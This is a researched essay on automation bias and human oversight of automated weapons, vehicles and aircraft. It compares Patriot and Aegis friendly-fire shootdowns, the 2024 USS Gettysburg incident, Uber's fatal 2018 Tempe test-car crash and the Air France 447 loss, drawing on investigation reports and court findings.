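An engineer at one of Patriot's main contractors told Hawley that the rules behind automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Once someone authorised Safeguard to start, its computer controlled the battle. That suited a nuclear war, in which commanders would accept almost any risk of error. Patriot works lower down, in airspace crowded with aircraft of several kinds and nationalities, where it is much easier to misidentify something. Its automatic mode also gave operators few chances to influence a decision short of stopping it.

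The Army understood some of this at first. Hawley's early studies supported the view that automatic mode was unsuitable against ordinary aircraft, because its rules could not handle unusual or ambiguous situations. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it issued guidance to units against using the mode.

In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews switched the system to automatic mode to engage Iraqi Scud missiles. Scientists soon disputed how well it had worked, and anecdotal reports described near misses with friendly aircraft. But no crew shot down a friendly aircraft, and the Army was very confident in the system after the war. Kahn and colleagues report that by 2002 official guidance had made automatic engagement the default.

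After 1991 the Army put less experienced people at the consoles and gave them less training, because a more automated weapon seemed to need less from its crew. Hawley argues that this was backwards, because someone who has to judge when a complex system is wrong needs to understand how it produces its results. The remaining training was meant to get crews certified for duty, and the Army's board criticised it for teaching rote drills rather than critical thinking. A crew that knows only the drills is unprepared for situations they don't cover.

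Hawley had warned of this in 1992 in a paper that applied existing research on automation to air defence. He also argued the point with the people who developed Patriot and its training, but did not persuade them. After the shootdowns, he gave the paper to the officer who had led the Army's inquiry. One of the inquiry's technical specialists later told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in the war.

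The warning was written 11 years in advance, so it is free of hindsight and is better evidence than most accident histories offer. But Hawley is describing how he himself was proved right, and the laboratory published the paper only in 2005, after the shootdowns. He also admits that specialists like him can predict the kinds of error that will occur much better than their number or timing. An Army planner in 1992 would have had a convincing list of possible mistakes, but no estimate of how often they would happen or what preventing them was worth.

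The account also can't show which precursor mattered most, because the Army changed the default, the crews and the training in the same decade. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, blamed a series of human and machine failures. Its list included Patriot's displays and software, so better training alone might not have saved either aircraft.

### What the Army fixed

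The Air Force, which controls Patriot units in the field, first reacted by withdrawing their authority to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can ask for permission, so this effectively took Patriot out of the war. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, but if it had, the rule that protected friendly pilots might have led to the deaths of soldiers on the ground. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

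In 2004 the general in charge of the Army's air defence centre asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The question led to a study by Hawley's laboratory and to several changes. The Army accepted that the system could be wrong, which Hawley thinks may be the most important change. It added checks to the chain of decisions before a shot. Training began to include incidents like those of 2003, and instructors taught trainees how to question the system's label for a track.

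Hawley reported in 2017 that much had stayed the same. Courses did not become substantially longer, and most of the new material was added to the old curriculum. Routine personnel practices still moved soldiers out of the job before they became very good at it. Crews still made mistakes like those of 2003 when the Army tested software upgrades with them, especially when events departed from the script. The Army may have improved since Hawley's report.

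US policy also requires "positive human control" over such weapons. Hawley says nobody has clearly defined this, and that officials consider the requirement met when there is little more than "a warm body" at the console. The crews in both shootdowns would have met that standard.

He sets three requirements for the prudent use of a system like Patriot. Users have to accept that it can fail, and build their trust through experience of when it works and when it doesn't. They also need expertise, which comes from hands-on practice with difficult cases. Finally, developers have to be able to change the design after they see crews use it. Pentagon purchasing tends to prevent this, because it fixes the specifications at the start and leaves most of the testing until the system is nearly finished, when a redesign would break the schedule and the budget.

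In the spacecraft experiment, practice with one kind of failure did not carry over to another, so Patriot crews would need to train with both false and missed tracks. A battery commander can improve drills, but no crew can meet the third requirement, because that would mean reopening a contract.

### The Navy's preference for people

The Navy has used Aegis since the 1980s with a stronger preference for human judgement. Kahn and colleagues describe several qualified sailors, both officers and enlisted, working together to identify a track. They can do this by hand even when the system is in an automatic setting. A 1991 Navy training manual warns that IFF equipment may be faulty and tells crews to have other aircraft look at a contact that does not reply. The manual puts the responsibility firmly on the sailors on watch.

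In July 1988, during the Iran-Iraq war, a serious failure of human judgement led the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with Aegis, to shoot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time. Its crew had warnings of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, USS Stark, the year before. The crew reported a descending military aircraft, although Aegis, according to Kahn and colleagues, correctly showed a climbing civilian one.

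This was nearly the reverse of the Tornado case, in which the crew followed a tool that was wrong. Here the crew seem to have misread Aegis, or to have seen what they feared. They had not rejected the system, so the case doesn't quite count as disuse. Either way, their judgement was at fault, so an order to rely on it would not have helped.

The 1991 manual is weaker evidence about Vincennes than it looks. The Navy issued it three years after the shootdown and may have become more careful because of it, so the manual can't show what the ship's crew had learned. Under the manual's default rule, if time is short and the correct IFF reply does not come, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A crew can therefore be suitably sceptical of its equipment and still have instructions that lead towards firing.

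### USS Gettysburg

In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US Navy F/A-18 Super Hornets that were returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Gettysburg was responsible for the air defence of the carrier's strike group, the ships and aircraft that sail with it. In December 2025 the Navy released a heavily redacted investigation report, which is 152 pages long according to Air Force Times. It covers far more of the background than the public record of Vincennes in Kahn and colleagues' study.

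The trouble began before the ships reached the Red Sea. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the strike group had planned to train together at sea for ten days but got only two, because the East Coast was short of refuelling ships. One official told investigators that the group had to tick off exercises and move on, with no chance to try another method when one didn't work. Gettysburg then spent much of the deployment away from the group, and had operated with it on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown.

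Two systems that help a crew recognise friendly aircraft had been failing for weeks: Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, and the IFF, which sometimes showed old information or failed to match its replies to the right tracks. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that crew members did not properly relay these failures up the chain of command, and that the sailors on watch that night did not know the IFF was not working. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF fault had turned up "across the board", not only on Gettysburg.

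On the evening of 21 December, the carrier's aircraft attacked Houthi forces in Yemen. Gettysburg's crew had taken no part in planning the attack, and the sailors in the ship's combat information centre, the room from which the crew directs combat, did not understand when the aircraft would leave or how they would return. Link 16 was down for about three hours. The Houthis responded with drones and missiles sooner than expected, and commanders switched some of the strike aircraft to defending the ships. This surprised Gettysburg's captain, who called his superiors to object.

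As the jets flew back, the watch in the combat information centre was changing over. A helicopter was landing on Gettysburg, which reduced the coverage of the ship's main radar, and the radar plane overhead had a fault. Observers on the cruiser believed that all the friendly aircraft had landed. The Super Hornets appeared on its screens as "unknown", and the team took them for anti-ship cruise missiles.

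Gettysburg fired two missiles within about a minute. The crew of the first jet saw one missile turn towards them and ejected just before it struck. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet, and everyone survived. The cruiser had also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it. Someone radioed, "Stop shooting at us," but the battle watch captain did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes.

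Investigators judged the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", and the Navy had already removed him from command in January 2025. They also found that sailors across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown but failed to provide "forceful backup", according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. The Navy uses this phrase to mean stepping in firmly when a colleague, even a senior one, is about to make a mistake. Investigators also thought the admiral in charge should have stopped the second shot, which he would have had about a minute to do.

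Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander who approved the report, wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk building up in the strike group from its equipment and inexperience. This is an unusually direct admission that some of the causes lay with commanders above the ship.

The Navy's own announcement, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), gives a narrower account. It lists three causes of the shootdown: too little joint training, a lack of forceful backup and a lack of cohesion. It doesn't mention the IFF or Link 16. Yet the Navy has since spent more than $55 million on correcting faults in Aegis, along with 15 training initiatives, which suggests that it took the equipment seriously as a cause.

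Investigators faulted Gettysburg's crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG*. Their reliance differed from the Patriot crews' because no computer had identified the jets as missiles. The team believed the identification systems were working, so the missing "friendly" label seemed to be evidence that the jets were not friendly. If somebody had told them about the IFF fault at the start of the watch, they would have had reason to treat "unknown" as a lack of information rather than a sign of a threat.

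### The F-15s over Kuwait

On 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three US F-15E fighters. All six crew members ejected and survived. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses" in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). This sounds like another mistake by a missile battery, perhaps an automated one.

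A ground-launched missile probably did not shoot down the US F-15s. The next day, people familiar with the incident said that this was no longer the leading theory and that they suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. In late September, Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo durante a Operação*, wrote that the public still had no full explanation of why the Kuwaitis misidentified the jets. No investigation report appears to be public. Without one, there is no basis for blaming automation or ruling it out, since a fighter pilot also depends on IFF. The same caution applies to a US F-16 lost near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December. Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'*, reports that another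 US aircraft had targeted it by mistake.

### Does policy explain the difference between the services?

Kahn and colleagues use Patriot and Aegis to argue that organisations can build automation bias into their work or guard against it. The two systems have similar capabilities, but the Army's guidance and training put more weight on the automation, while the Navy's put more on human judgement. Patriot crews trusted their system when it was wrong, whereas the crew of Vincennes failed to use correct information from Aegis. Kahn and colleagues do not claim that the Navy's approach is safe, but they attribute much of the difference in the crews' behaviour to policy.

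The argument is plausible, and Hawley's history of Patriot supports the part about the Army. The comparison between the services adds less support than it seems to, because they differ in much more than policy. Patriot crews in 2003 were guarding against ballistic missiles, which leave very little time for human judgement, so the Army may have chosen automatic mode because of the threat. The threat could then explain both the policy and the errors. A cruiser also has a different crew and radar, and different aircraft fly near it.

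There are also too few events to compare the services reliably. Leaving out near misses, the comparison rests on two Patriot shootdowns and two by Aegis ships, so the totals don't favour either service. Even a count of four to zero would be weak evidence of a difference, because if both services were equally likely to cause each shootdown, all four would fall on the same service one time in eight by chance (2 × ½ × ½ × ½ × ½).

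No one has comparable figures for how often crews got it right. Hawley's two in 11 is a frightening rate for Patriot. For the Navy, Air Force Times reports more than 200 Houthi attempts to attack its forces before the Gettysburg shootdown, but that figure counts attempted attacks, not engagements by Aegis crews, so comparing the two would be misleading.

The Gettysburg shootdown happened a month after Kahn and colleagues published their study, and it provided an accidental test of their argument. The argument implies that a service that teaches its sailors to doubt their equipment should be less prone to misplaced trust, but investigators found misplaced trust on Gettysburg. One incident can't refute a claim about a whole service, though this one fits better with the simpler explanation that the crew's behaviour depended on what they had practised together and what they knew about the state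 of their equipment that night. Those conditions are also organisational, but they have little to do with whether official doctrine favours people or machines.

The Army could run an experiment that tests the effect of policy more directly than any comparison with the Navy. It already runs Patriot crews through simulated battles when it upgrades the software, and Hawley reports that crews still make the old mistakes in these simulations. The Army could randomly assign these crews to start in automatic or semi-automatic mode, give both groups the same training and false tracks, and count the friendly aircraft each group shot down and the missiles each let through.

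## Uber's automated test car in Tempe, 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's own driving system. Rafaela Vasquez, who worked for Uber's self-driving car division, the Advanced Technologies Group, was in the car, on a route she had completed 73 times. She was alone and had very little to do, whereas Patriot and Aegis crews work in teams and made their worst errors during combat.

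The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents. Its investigators had the car's data, video of the driver's seat and Uber's internal records, so they could compare what people said afterwards with what the equipment recorded.

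### The last 5.6 seconds

Uber's software detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It classified each object as a vehicle, a bicycle, a pedestrian or "other", and used the classification to predict the object's path. For example, it predicted that a vehicle would continue along its lane and that an "other" object would stay where it was.

| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
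|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; classified as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | "Other", not moving | Looking down |
| 4.2 | Vehicle, at first not moving, then travelling in the next lane | Looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, at first not moving, then travelling in the next lane | Looking down |
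| 1.5 | "Other", partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path; recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second | Looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Takes the wheel, at 39 mph |

The car first detected Herzberg early enough to stop, since full braking from 44 mph would have taken about two seconds. But each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it kept losing the evidence that she was moving steadily towards the car's lane. To predict that she would cross away from a crosswalk, the software had to keep classifying her as a pedestrian, which it never did.

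Uber's engineers had not designed the software to expect people to cross the road in such places, although the company knew that they did. Its training course prepared operators for these pedestrians, and operators told investigators that they met them routinely. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

Uber called the one-second delay "action suppression". It applied when avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about 0.7 g, or a more abrupt change in braking than the software allowed. During that second, in which the car travelled about 60 feet, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, while the operator was supposed to take over. Uber introduced the delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently when it didn't need to. But the car gave no alert when the delay began,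 so an operator could learn of the emergency only by seeing it.

If the danger remained after the delay, the software braked hard only when this would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, although harder braking would have made the impact less severe. Removing the delay would probably not have saved Herzberg, because by then the car could not avoid her within its braking limits.

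### Where the operator was looking

The car was moving for 31.5 of the 39 minutes it spent on public roads. Vasquez spent 34 per cent of that time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put a phone before setting off. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds and came on the stretch of road where the car hit Herzberg on its next lap. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, seven of them for at least three seconds.

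Her account with a video service was streaming a television show from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m. She told investigators that just before the crash she had been using the tablet on which operators recorded events, but it had recorded no input from her in the previous 19 minutes. Her lawyers later said she had been reading work messages on a company phone on her knee while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat (Newsday, 2023). The camera did not show which screen she was looking at. If the lawyers were right, Uber's messages helped to distract her, but she was still not watching the road.

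Investigators had good evidence of automation complacency in this case, which is unusual, because the video would have shown the same behaviour by the operator even if Herzberg had not been there. The software was still in development and Uber expected it to make mistakes, so no reasonable rate of checking would have allowed the operator to go 26 seconds without looking at the road.

### From two people in the car to one

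When Vasquez began training in 2017, every test car carried two people. One sat in the driver's seat, ready to take over. The other sat beside the driver with a laptop, followed the car's path and noted anything unusual. In September and October 2017, Uber gave both jobs to the driver.

Uber told investigators that it had moved from two operators per car to one because a new tablet made note-taking simple enough for one person, and because the change let it put more test cars on the road. The tablet did make note-taking easier, but as the NTSB points out, the driver now had to do it as well as watch the road, and had to look away from the road to do it.

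How much protection the second person had provided is harder to judge. In the laboratory, adding a second person did not reduce errors when that person also had other work, as Uber's note-takers did. But a colleague in the next seat would probably have noticed a driver looking down for 26 seconds. Most people would also hesitate to watch television at work in front of someone who could report them. The NTSB similarly regards the second operator as both a reminder of the driver's responsibilities and an extra observer.

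Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's testing operations, proposed returning a co-driver to each car (Leftlane News, *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident*, 2018). The Information, which published his email to the head of the self-driving unit and other executives, reports that he warned of badly trained backup drivers who kept their jobs despite repeated mistakes. He also wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage".

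Like Hawley's paper on Patriot, the email is free of hindsight. It doesn't show that executives ignored Miller, because five days is a short time to reverse a staffing policy. His accident figures are also hard to reconcile with Uber's. According to Fortune (2018), Miller wrote that in February a car was "damaged nearly every other day", whereas Uber's records list 37 crashes and incidents in the 18 months before Herzberg's death. In 33 of those, another vehicle hit the test car. The records cover only cars in autonomous mode, and Miller may also have been counting other damage.

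### Safeguards that depended on the same person

The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber said this was because their radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands.

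Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system switched on, using 20 variations in how Herzberg might have walked. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, even if the driver did nothing. Volvo had an interest in this result, and the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, got a similar result on a closed track, where a real car either avoided a moving dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

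Uber had also installed cameras facing its operators. Supervisors could have used the video to check whether operators were watching the road, but they rarely looked at it, and usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. Uber's policy was to dismiss anyone who did this, but it dismissed nine and retrained the other nine.

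Uber kept no record of how many videos its managers checked, so the 18 cases of phone use in 11 months don't show how common it was. Even so, they gave managers a reason to check more often. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed video of Vasquez before the crash. She had no disciplinary record, and in late 2017 she received a performance award for professionalism, collaboration and initiative.

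Uber had a reason for each decision, and each might have been tolerable if the other safeguards had remained. But Uber relied on the operator to compensate for what the software missed, the disabled Volvo automatic braking and the one-second delay. It also removed the colleague who might have kept her alert, and seldom checked whether she was paying attention.

Safeguards protect best when they fail independently. Three safeguards that each fail one time in ten will all fail together only once in a thousand times if their failures are unrelated. But if all three depend on one person watching the road, they fail together whenever that person looks away. Vasquez was looking down for a third of the time the car was moving.

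### Four parts of a safety management system

At the time of the crash, Uber's self-driving unit employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. The head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, also managed safety. The same person was therefore responsible for both running the tests and deciding whether they were too risky.

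The NTSB organised its criticism around the four parts of a safety management system, a formal way for an organisation to find and control its risks. The Federal Aviation Administration promotes these systems in aviation, and other transport industries have adopted them.

| Part | What it does | What the NTSB found at Uber |
|---|---|---|
| Safety policy | Sets out rules, methods and who is responsible | No safety plan; some rules applied only now and then |
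| Safety risk management | Identifies hazards and decides what controls they need | Too few backups for software that was likely to fail |
| Safety assurance | Checks whether the controls work and looks for new risks | Cameras in the cars, but little review of the video |
| Safety promotion | Trains staff and communicates what safety requires | Phone rule inside a larger booklet, with no separate signature |

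The phone ban shows why an organisation needs all four. Uber had a rule (policy) and covered it in the first week of training (promotion). But it should also have recognised that a driver with nothing to do would be tempted to break the rule, and added something to counter the temptation (risk management). It should then have found out how many drivers broke the rule anyway (assurance).

The NTSB attributed these failings to an inadequate safety culture, meaning the shared and individual values, attitudes and skills that shape how an organisation manages safety. This explanation risks being circular, as "complacency" does, but the NTSB mostly avoids the problem by listing practices that anyone could have checked before the crash. Some of these practices did not contribute to the crash. For example, Uber never tested Vasquez for drugs, despite its own policy, but investigators found no sign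 that she was impaired. They cite the missing tests as evidence of how the company treated its safety rules in general.

Uber also faced little outside scrutiny. Arizona did not require companies to apply for permission to test automated cars with a person inside. The federal road safety regulator had published guidance, but safety reports were voluntary, and the regulator did not assess the ones it received.

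### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. It put a second person back in each car and made that person responsible for taking notes. A new camera system sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. Drivers could spend no more than four hours of a shift at the wheel, with a compulsory break after two.

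After the crash, engineers removed the one-second delay and allowed hard braking even when it could only soften an impact. They also changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and to account for pedestrians crossing anywhere. Uber got Volvo's emergency braking to work alongside its own system by moving its radars to another frequency and agreeing with Volvo which braking commands should take priority. There had been a real technical obstacle to running both systems together, but the companies could have overcome it before the crash.

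Uber set up a safety department independent of the development and testing teams, and hired people with long experience in safety management to run it. Any employee could now report a concern and ask for testing to stop. The company expected to need four or five years to put its full safety management system in place.

In Uber's own simulation, the September 2018 software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. But nobody can tell which changes made the testing safer, because Uber introduced them together and lowered its test speeds at the same time. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay, but it had only tried this at up to 25 mph, and the car in Tempe was going at 44 mph.

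In July 2018, Pennsylvania published guidance under which companies testing above 25 mph need either two operators or one with enhanced training. State officials told the NTSB that the Tempe crash had strongly influenced them. Arizona had made no comparable change by the time the NTSB reported in November 2019, and other companies could still test there as Uber had.

### The dispute over probable cause

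The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and inadequate measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did. Tests had found a high level of methamphetamine in Herzberg's blood.

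Marc Green argues in *Death By Uber 4* that the NTSB's conclusion contradicts its own analysis. The NTSB says that people are very poor at monitoring reliable automation, and Uber gave Vasquez that task. Green thinks investigators use "probable cause" for whatever happened closest to the accident and call earlier decisions "contributing". He adds that the NTSB did not apply this consistently, because the software's failure and Herzberg's step into the car's path were just as close. In his view, Uber had far more time and knowledge to prevent the crash than Vasquez did.

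Green's argument is weaker where he claims that Vasquez's looking away made no difference, because few people supervising such a car would have avoided Herzberg. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver could have seen her from 3.9 seconds before impact, and could have stopped by braking fully within the next 1.9 seconds. That is hard to do at night, when a driver does not expect someone to be there. In a police test an officer saw a colleague in dark clothes from 637 feet away, but he was driving at 5 mph and looking for a pedestrian. An attentive driver might therefore have hit Herzberg anyway, but would probably have braked before the last fraction of a second.

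Boredom also doesn't fully explain the television show. It began streaming about three minutes before the car reached a public road, too early for that night's drive to have bored her. She may have learned from dozens of uneventful trips that she could get away with watching, but she knew the rule and had been trained for the hazard.

The NTSB states that it does not assign fault or blame, and these facts support its wording. So does its finding that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe, despite all of Uber's failings. But by the same reasoning, leaving Volvo's automatic braking on would probably have saved Herzberg despite Vasquez's inattention. The evidence supports both claims but does not explain why one failure is the cause and the other a contribution. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, came close to Green's position when he called the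 actions of both the operator and the driving system "symptoms of a deeper problem", according to IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit’s Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019).

The wording matters because most people read only the conclusion. In 2023 Newsday reported that the NTSB had found Vasquez's inattention to be "the main cause". In this way, an operator can become what some writers call a "moral crumple zone", the person who takes the blame for a system they only partly controlled.

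### How the criminal cases ended

The local prosecutor's office, in Maricopa County, had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County. In March 2019 the Yavapai county attorney wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company (Polk, 2019). Her letter gives no reasons. She returned the case to Maricopa County and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen, because the video of the collision probably did not show this accurately.

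Uber settled with Herzberg's family (Fortune, 2019) and never faced criminal charges. Maricopa County charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez's lawyer told the court that a crash was only a matter of time once Uber had put her in the car without a second employee. The prosecutor replied that she "had one job and one job only", to watch the road. That had been the driver's main job when Uber put two people in each car. By March 2018 Vasquez also had to watch for unusual software behaviour and record it on the tablet, although she was not doing so when the car hit Herzberg.

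## Air France 447 and pilots' manual flying skills

On 1 June 2009, the autopilot disconnected on Air France flight AF447 from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, and the two copilots immediately took over. Four minutes and 23 seconds later, the Airbus A330 hit the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Unlike Vasquez, who looked up too late to help, these pilots knew within seconds that something was wrong. They had to fly by hand at 35,000 feet and work out what had happened. They failed at both, although the engines and flight controls worked throughout.

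The most detailed account is the *Final Report* (2012) by the BEA, the French agency that investigates air accidents. The BEA could reconstruct the last minutes of the flight only after searchers recovered the flight recorders from the seabed, 23 months after the crash.

### What the automation had been doing

On an A330 the autopilot steers, and a separate system called autothrust sets the engine power. A flight director shows where to steer by moving two crossbars on each pilot's main display. When pilots fly by hand, they move a sidestick, and computers move the control surfaces in response.

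The computers normally also apply flight-envelope protections, which limit the aircraft's pitch, bank, speed and angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air). As the angle of attack grows, lift increases up to a point and then falls, and the wing stalls. Pilots recover by lowering the nose. With the protections working, an A330 can't stall even if a pilot holds the stick all the way back.

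All of this depends on airspeed, which the aircraft measures with three forward-facing tubes called Pitot probes. In high cloud, ice crystals can block them, usually for a minute or two. When AF447's speed readings suddenly fell and disagreed with one another, the computers disconnected the autopilot and autothrust. They also switched to "alternate law", a fallback mode without angle-of-attack protection, leaving a spoken warning as the only automatic safeguard against a stall.

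The crew still had a flyable aircraft. In alternate law, an A330 practically holds level flight by itself, and the pilot needs only moderate inputs to keep the wings level. Air France had a procedure for unreliable airspeed, in which pilots switch off the flight directors and fly by pitch and thrust. The ice also cleared, and every airspeed display was correct again within about a minute.

### From the disconnection to the sea

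The less experienced copilot was flying from the right-hand seat. At 2:10:05 he said "I have the controls", moved the stick sharply from side to side to level the wings, and raised the nose to 11 degrees above the horizon in ten seconds. The aircraft was soon climbing at up to 7,000 feet a minute, which an airliner at that height can do only by losing speed.

His colleague called out the loss of airspeed and the switch to alternate law. He noticed the climb and asked several times for a descent. The copilot at the controls lowered the nose somewhat, but the aircraft kept climbing. Neither pilot called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure.

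The stall warning began at 2:10:51 and sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The copilot applied full thrust and kept pulling back. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and began to fall. The captain, who had left for a rest eight minutes before the disconnection, returned at 2:11:42. By then the aircraft was back near the altitude at which he had left it, but it was dropping at about 10,000 feet a minute with its nose up and an angle of attack above 40 degrees. None of the three pilots identified the stall. The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28.

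### Why the stall warning could mislead

The stall warning relied on angle-of-attack sensors, which need enough airflow to give a valid reading. To prevent false warnings, the computers rejected the sensors' readings whenever the measured airspeed was below 60 knots. Just after the captain returned to the cockpit, AF447 was so deeply stalled that its measured airspeed fell below this threshold, and the warning stopped. When the copilot correctly pushed the nose down, the readings became valid and the warning started again. Pulling back was the wrong action but silenced the warning, and he responded to it this way at least twice.

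This can't explain the first 54 seconds, when the warning was working and nobody mentioned it. The BEA also thought it was doubtless too late to recover the aircraft by the time the captain returned. It suggested several reasons why the copilots may have missed or disbelieved the warning while there was still time to act on it.

- The warning had already sounded twice, very briefly, just after the disconnection, and may have seemed false. Crews in earlier incidents had also doubted it.
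- Another alert had sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning began, so the copilots may not have picked out the new sound.
- The flight director's crossbars had disappeared and then come back, now set for a climb of 1,400 feet a minute. A pilot who followed them would have kept the nose up.
- A stalling aircraft shakes. The copilots' training had linked this shaking, called buffet, to flying too fast as well as to stalling, but on an A330 it occurs only near a stall. The copilot at the controls later said, "I have the impression we have speed", and cut the thrust to idle.

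These explanations are inferences from recordings. The recorders did not store what the right-hand display showed, and nobody could ask the pilot what he had heard or believed.

### What the industry knew beforehand

Airbus and Air France had studied earlier cases of blocked probes and decided to fit a different model. Air France modified its first aircraft on 30 May 2009, two days before the crash. The work became urgent after the crash, and Air France had replaced the probes on all its A330s and A340s by 11 June. The European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had also reviewed the incidents but decided not to make the change compulsory.

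The airline, the manufacturer and the regulators thought the risk was under control because a procedure existed and no crew in the known incidents had strayed far from its flight path. They looked at how those flights had ended and overlooked the crews' repeated failure to use the procedure.

The earlier incidents also let investigators compare AF447 with flights that ended safely, which they usually cannot do. Other crews had skipped the procedure and doubted the stall warning without losing control, so the steep climb does more than those two failures to explain why AF447 ended differently.

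Neither copilot had practised manual flying or the unreliable-airspeed procedure at high altitude. In Air France's simulator exercise, which was set at low altitude, all three speed readings drifted together, so no alarm sounded, and the pilots knew what to expect. On AF447, faulty airspeed readings set off a rush of messages about their consequences, but none identified the readings as the cause.

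Stall training had similar gaps. The copilots had met stalls in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions at low altitude, where full thrust helps much more than at high altitude. Airbus's training manual stated that the flight-envelope protections made it unnecessary to train pilots to recover from unusual attitudes. Pilots would need that training only when the protections were lost, which is close to the irony Bainbridge described.

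The captain had also left without clearly naming a deputy. He implied that the copilot at the controls was in charge, although the other copilot had far more experience and a management job at the airline. Leadership passed to the more experienced man without either saying so. At 2:11:37 he took control of the aircraft without announcing it, and the less experienced copilot took it back almost at once, also unannounced. Air France had no specific training for a crew of two copilots, which probably made matters worse, but the BEA found nothing the captain could have done better in the handover that would have changed the outcome.

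More broadly, it criticises the assumption behind the procedures. Designers and regulators expected a crew to steady the aircraft, diagnose the fault and then find the right procedure. A badly surprised crew can fail at the first two steps together and never reach the third, so these safeguards, like Uber's, were not independent.

Outside inspectors were unlikely to notice such weaknesses. They carried out about 80 inspections a year at Air France, which operated 350,000 flights, and crews generally knew how to behave when someone was watching. But an internal Air France report on events and accidents found that the flying abilities of long-haul pilots were sometimes poor and that general aeronautical knowledge had declined.

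### The criminal case

French investigating judges dropped the case against Air France and Airbus in 2019, but an appeal court sent both companies to trial in 2021. The trial court acquitted them in April 2023. It found errors of imprudence but "no indisputable link of causality" with the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter and fined each €225,000, the maximum (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026).

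The Cour d'appel de Paris's *Les fautes retenues* (2026) lists four faults by Airbus and two by Air France. Airbus did not provide a cockpit message naming the cause of the failure, did not introduce a stall-recovery procedure in time, and was slow to inform airlines. It also rated the failure "major", though the court thought it should have been "hazardous". The higher rating would have allowed EASA to require better training and to ground the aircraft. Air France trained its crews inadequately and mishandled their reports of icing incidents in 2008 and 2009.

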